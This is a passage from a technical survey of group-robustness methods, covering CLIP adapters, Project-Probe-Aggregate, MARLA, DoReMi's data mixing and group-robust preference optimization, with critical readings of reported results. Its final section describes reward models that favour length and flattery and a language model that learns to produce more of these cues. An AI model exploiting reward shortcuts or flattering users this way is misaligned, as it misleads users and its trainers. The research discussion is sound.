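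On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter beat the next-best method that uses frozen vectors by about 20 points. On CelebA, most of the gain seems to come from resampling, because upsampling the zero-shot mistakes and refitting a linear classifier reached 89.6%, against 90.0% for the contrastive adapter. On the other two datasets in the table, the plain ERM adapter did better than the contrastive one. The largest gain over zero-shot classification that Zhang and Ré report for the contrastive adapter with this encoder is 56 points, on Living-17, where the plain adapter gained 65.

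A small adapter also needs little data. With 100 Waterbirds training images, only one of them from the smallest group, the contrastive adapter was 20.8 points better than zero-shot classification on the worst group, while a ResNet-50 trained with Spread Spurious Attribute was 17.6 points worse.

This method needs no group labels for the training data, but Zhang and Ré tuned it using group labels on the validation data. They compared it with an ERM probe and an ERM adapter, but not with a class-balanced version of either, although class balancing takes almost no extra work and had worked well on CelebA in other experiments.

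### Project-Probe-Aggregate

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA; Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also infers groups from the mistakes of a biased model. It biases the model by removing class information from CLIP's features.

**Project.** Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the text vectors of the K class names. The matrix

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

removes from an image vector x everything that lies in the directions of those text vectors. A linear classifier trained on Πx has to predict the class from what remains, which includes the background. Its loss corrects for class sizes, so that its mistakes do not simply fall on the rarer class.

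Zhu and colleagues justify this step with linear regression. Removing core features raises the weight on the spurious feature when that feature can substitute for the removed part. Suppose the label and the background are each +1 or −1 and agree 95% of the time, and the projection removes everything about the bird. The weight on the background then rises by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. In practice, the projection removes only two of the 1,024 directions in CLIP ResNet-50's vectors, one for each class name, so some information about the bird probably remains.

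**Probe.** Each training image gets a pseudo-group made up of its class and whether the biased classifier got it right. A new linear classifier then learns to predict the pseudo-group from the full image vector. If h_g is its score for group g and β_g is the group's share of the training data, the loss is

−ln [ exp(h_g + τ ln β_g) / Σ_g' exp(h_g' + τ ln β_g') ]

where τ is a setting, best near 1. The added term is strongly negative for small groups. If the pseudo-groups matched the true groups on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land would need a score 4.1 higher than landbirds on land to get the same probability in training. The classifier learns to provide that margin, and it keeps it at test time, when the added term is gone.

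In the aggregation step, PPA adds the weight vectors of each class's groups to get a single vector for that class. The final classifier predicts only the class, so it doesn't need to identify an image's group.

Zhu and colleagues claim that this rule minimizes the average error over the groups. But the optimal rule adds the groups' likelihoods, while PPA adds their logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. Suppose an image has a likelihood of 0.60 among waterbirds on water, 0.02 among waterbirds on land, 0.20 among landbirds on water and 0.10 among landbirds on land. The sums are 0.62 for waterbirds and 0.30 for landbirds, so the optimal rule predicts "waterbird". The products are 0.012 and 0.020, so PPA predicts "landbird". The two rules agree when the bird and the background give independent evidence, so the claim is better read as an approximation.

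### How well PPA finds the minority, and what that is worth

On the Waterbirds training set, PPA flagged 45 of the 56 worst-group images (80.4% recall), and 44.3% of the images it flagged belonged to that group (precision). JTT flagged 44 of the 56 (78.6% recall) with 24.1% precision, and contrastive adapters had 46.4% recall and 15.6% precision. PPA's improvement over JTT is almost entirely in precision, because it flagged about 100 images in total and JTT flagged about 180.

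The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for methods that all train on frozen CLIP encoders. ViT-L/14 is a larger encoder than ResNet-50. The backgrounds in this version of MetaShift are indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Method | Training group labels | ResNet-50: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ViT-L/14: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 54.2 | 55.0 | 86.2 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 93.2 |
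| Linear probe, ERM | No | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 28.3 | 84.6 |
| JTT | No | 61.7 | 60.2 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | No | 83.7 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 91.3 |
| CFR | No | 76.9 | 73.7 | 81.5 | 88.2 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
| PPA | No | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 75.1 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.9 |

With the ResNet-50 encoder, Zhu and colleagues report that PPA beats CFR, which they call the previous best method, by 7.4, 17.4 and 9.3 points. CFR pulls image vectors toward the center of their class. But the contrastive adapter was stronger than CFR on Waterbirds and CelebA, where PPA leads the adapter by only 0.6 and 1.1 points. With ViT-L/14, CFR beats PPA on Waterbirds. PPA's advantage is its consistency across datasets, and it needs only 4,096 trainable parameters with ResNet-50.

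PPA's correction for group size contributes more than its projection. Without the projection, PPA reached 81.6% on Waterbirds but only 70.0% on CelebA. Without the correction for group size, it reached 54.4% and 29.4%. With true group labels instead of inferred ones, it reached 86.8% and 91.5%, so better group inference could add at most a few points.

Zhu and colleagues also relied on validation group labels, because they chose models by worst-group validation accuracy. They used the last checkpoint only for the action photograph dataset from Nam and colleagues, which has no validation set. On that dataset, PPA scored 76.8% with the ResNet-50 encoder, 2.4 points above zero-shot, and 91.5% with ViT-L/14, 2.5 points above the ERM probe.

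The baselines may be unreliable. The ERM probe's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those of Zhang and Ré, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them. But the zero-shot scores differ. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, Zhang and Ré report a worst-group accuracy of 62.1%, while Zhu and colleagues report 27.0%. Different prompts are a likely reason, and a gain over zero-shot classification means little unless the prompt is known.

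Freezing the encoder can also limit performance. Idrissi and colleagues' fully trained ERM model narrowly beat PPA with CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. A fully trained ConvNeXt Large with DFR, which does use group labels, beat PPA with either encoder on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Naming the spurious attribute in words

If a model accepts text, a developer can also supply group information by describing the attribute instead of labeling images. The simplest way is to include the description in the prompt, as in "a waterbird on a land background". In Zhang and Ré's tests with the ResNet-50 encoder, such prompts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.6% to 55.9% but lowered it on CelebA from 74.0% to 70.8%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, such prompts lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets with the same encoder but raised it on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9% with ViT-L/14.

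Another method, Orth-Cali, removes the directions associated with the bias from the text vectors and needs no training images. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, it raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 26.5% to 68.8% on Waterbirds and from 27.0% to 76.1% on CelebA. With the ResNet-50 encoder, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 20 points but lowered average accuracy from 92.4% to 78.7%. Orth-Cali is useful for a developer with no labeled data, but PPA had higher worst-group accuracy in all of these cases.

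Both techniques require someone to know the attribute in advance. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 method that discovers visual biases through keywords, but they don't compare PPA with it. Discovering the attribute is the harder problem, as the UrbanCars tests of language-model suggestions showed.

### Correcting only the directions where errors concentrate

The rank-constrained method MARLA uses neither text nor group labels. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested it on ImageNet-pretrained ResNets, BERT and small networks for hospital records, so the results are weak evidence about vision-language models. But MARLA has the same goal of repairing an already trained network with little compute.

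MARLA trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and computes features z for the other 20%. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Apart from a missing class-balancing factor, these are the weights that AFR uses. MARLA then computes the covariance of the features under these weights and keeps its top k eigenvectors, V_k, which are the directions in which the poorly handled examples vary most. Finally, it adds a correction to the network's class scores f(x):

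f(x) + Aᵀ V_kᵀ z

Only the matrix A is trainable, and it starts at zero, so the network's initial predictions are unchanged. With two classes and k = 5, A has ten entries, compared with about 4,000 weights in a ResNet50's last layer. Training the whole last layer instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for ERM and then MARLA.

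| Network for images / text | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 / BERT | 69.1 → 90.1 | 57.6 → 82.8 | 41.7 → 75.3 | 66.4 → 69.7 |
| ResNet-101 / BERT-Large | 68.7 → 79.1 | 48.9 → 78.3 | 28.8 → 76.3 | 73.0 → 74.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.2 → 81.5 | 47.4 → 73.1 | 24.6 → 77.1 | not tested |

In the first row, Gourabathina and colleagues tuned both methods by worst-class accuracy, without group labels. MARLA's lead would shrink to 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CelebA if it were compared with the ERM models that Idrissi and colleagues tuned with group labels. Its gain on Waterbirds is half as large with the bigger ResNets, and its gain with BERT-Large is smaller than the variation between runs.

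Gourabathina and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer knows only some of the groups. On CivilComments, they tuned each method on one identity, such as Muslim, and measured its score on the worst group across all identities. The methods' ranges overlapped almost completely, with MARLA scoring 65.2% to 66.8%, DFR 64.0% to 66.5%, and group DRO 62.9% to 66.7%.

One of their hospital datasets, GRACE, shows why groups should be split by label. Its groups are defined only by age and sex, and ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. But a separate table shows that the ERM model detects only 2.3% of the patients with the outcome it is supposed to predict. MARLA detects 78.1% of them, a much more important gain than its 0.9 points in worst-group accuracy. However, the two tables can't describe the same MARLA model. One gives it an average accuracy of 95.8%, but in the other it is right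 on 91.3% of patients without the outcome and 78.1% of those with it, so its average accuracy can't be above 91.3%.

### Group DRO as a way to choose pretraining data

The most direct use of group DRO for language models is in pretraining. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) treats each source of text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, as a group and uses group DRO to decide how much of each to include. The goal was a better model for the same amount of training, so the experiment doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts within a source.

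Plain group DRO would fail here because some text is inherently hard to predict. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 on chat logs and 2.0 on legal text, and a fully trained model of the same size has 2.9 and 1.5. Group DRO would emphasize chat logs, where only 0.1 remains to be learned, over legal text, where 0.5 does. DoReMi therefore uses the excess loss, the difference from a reference model:

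min_θ max_α Σ_i α_i · [loss of θ on source i − loss of the reference on source i]

where the weights α_i add up to one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the usual mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with the group DRO algorithm on the excess loss, and record the average of the weights α over training.
3. Discard the proxy and train the large model on data drawn according to those average weights.

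Xie and colleagues used 280-million-parameter models to choose the training data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model. The two small training runs took 8% as much computation as the large one. On The Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, the method raised general web text from 11% to 61% of the data and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model still predicted text from all 22 sources better than one trained on the default mixture, and its loss on the worst source was 1.46 instead of 1.71. Its accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 points higher on average, and it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

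The Pile's default weights were a rule of thumb, so DoReMi's gain there is over an untuned mixture. GLaM, a dataset with eight sources, already had a tuned mixture. One round of DoReMi did about as well there as equal weights, and a second round matched the tuned mixture. DoReMi used none of the test tasks, whereas the tuned mixture had been chosen using tasks that were part of the evaluation.

Group DRO was less successful at training the model itself. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy trained with Group DRO was worse than an ordinarily trained model on all 22 sources, with a worst-source loss of 2.11 against 1.94. A new model of the same size, trained on data resampled with the proxy's weights, reached 1.92 and beat the ordinary model on 19 sources. Xie and colleagues suspect the new model did better because its data was resampled, whereas the proxy's loss was reweighted. Weights from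 their larger proxy also worked less well for the 8-billion-parameter model than weights from the 280-million-parameter proxy, so they recommend a small proxy.

### Groups of people with different preferences

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of responses to the same prompt x, where a person preferred y_w to y_l. It compares the model π with the model before fine-tuning, π_ref:

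h = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

and minimizes the average of −log σ(β·h), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and β is a setting. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace this average with the largest of the group averages. Their groups are people, such as those from different countries or company teams, or topics, such as mathematics and chemistry.

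Suppose that fine-tuning has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, and that β is 1. The loss is 0.22 for people who prefer the first response and 1.61 for those who prefer the second. If 90% prefer the first, the average loss is 0.36, far below the minority's 1.61. Reweighting the groups can't produce a single answer that satisfies both. The lowest worst-case loss is 0.69, which both groups have when the model favors neither response.

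Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. Group DRO for classifiers, by contrast, keeps group labels out of the model's input. The worst-group objective then keeps training from neglecting small groups' preferences.

The algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and the model, as group DRO does. It draws groups in proportion to their size instead of equally often, so it multiplies each loss by N/N_g, the total number of pairs divided by the number in the drawn group. For example, a group with 5% of the data is drawn in one step out of twenty, and its loss is multiplied by twenty.

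On opinion data from around the world, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences in loss between groups than with non-robust preference optimization. Their guarantee that the game between model and group weights has a solution applies only when just the last layer is trained. They also warn that optimizing for the worst group may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between worst-group and average performance.

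### Length and flattery in reward models

The older way to train on preferences is to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models can learn shortcuts, such as favoring long answers or answers that agree with the user (sycophancy).

Preference data can closely parallel *Waterbirds*. If annotators usually prefer the longer of two answers, the pairs in which they preferred the shorter one form the minority group. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) built such a dataset for sycophancy by adding a flattering phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If those additions are independent, only the preferred response has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected response has it in 4%.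 When just one response has the phrase, it is therefore the preferred one 94% of the time, almost as often as the background matches the bird type in the Waterbirds training set.

Recent methods mostly don't use group DRO, although it would be a natural fit. One 2026 paper separates the features that determine quality from the rest, and its reward model is less sensitive to length and flattery than strong baselines are. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a regularization term to training and checks the result on rewritten answers with the same content but different lengths. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to identify what makes an answer good, rather than what is misleading. It then trains on pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities, and on pairs that differ only in other ways, which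 it labels as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points.

Earlier work on reward learning does use group weights. Ramesh and colleagues describe it as weighting the loss by topic (helpful versus harmless), so the groups are not combinations of a preference and a misleading cue.

The nearest equivalent to group balancing is a preference dataset balanced by length, one of several remedies that *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists. Its drawback is that some questions do need a long answer, whereas the background in Waterbirds never determines the type of bird. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier experiments found that length balancing weakened the link between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences. It also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators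 wanted the longer answer. The direction of the bias varies too. For example, the baseline reward models in the sycophancy study favored shorter answers on mathematical problems.

Correcting only for length can also move the problem to another misleading feature, as correcting one cue did on UrbanCars. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely to replace length. The language model is trained to raise its reward, so it will tend to produce more of whichever misleading feature the reward model still favors.
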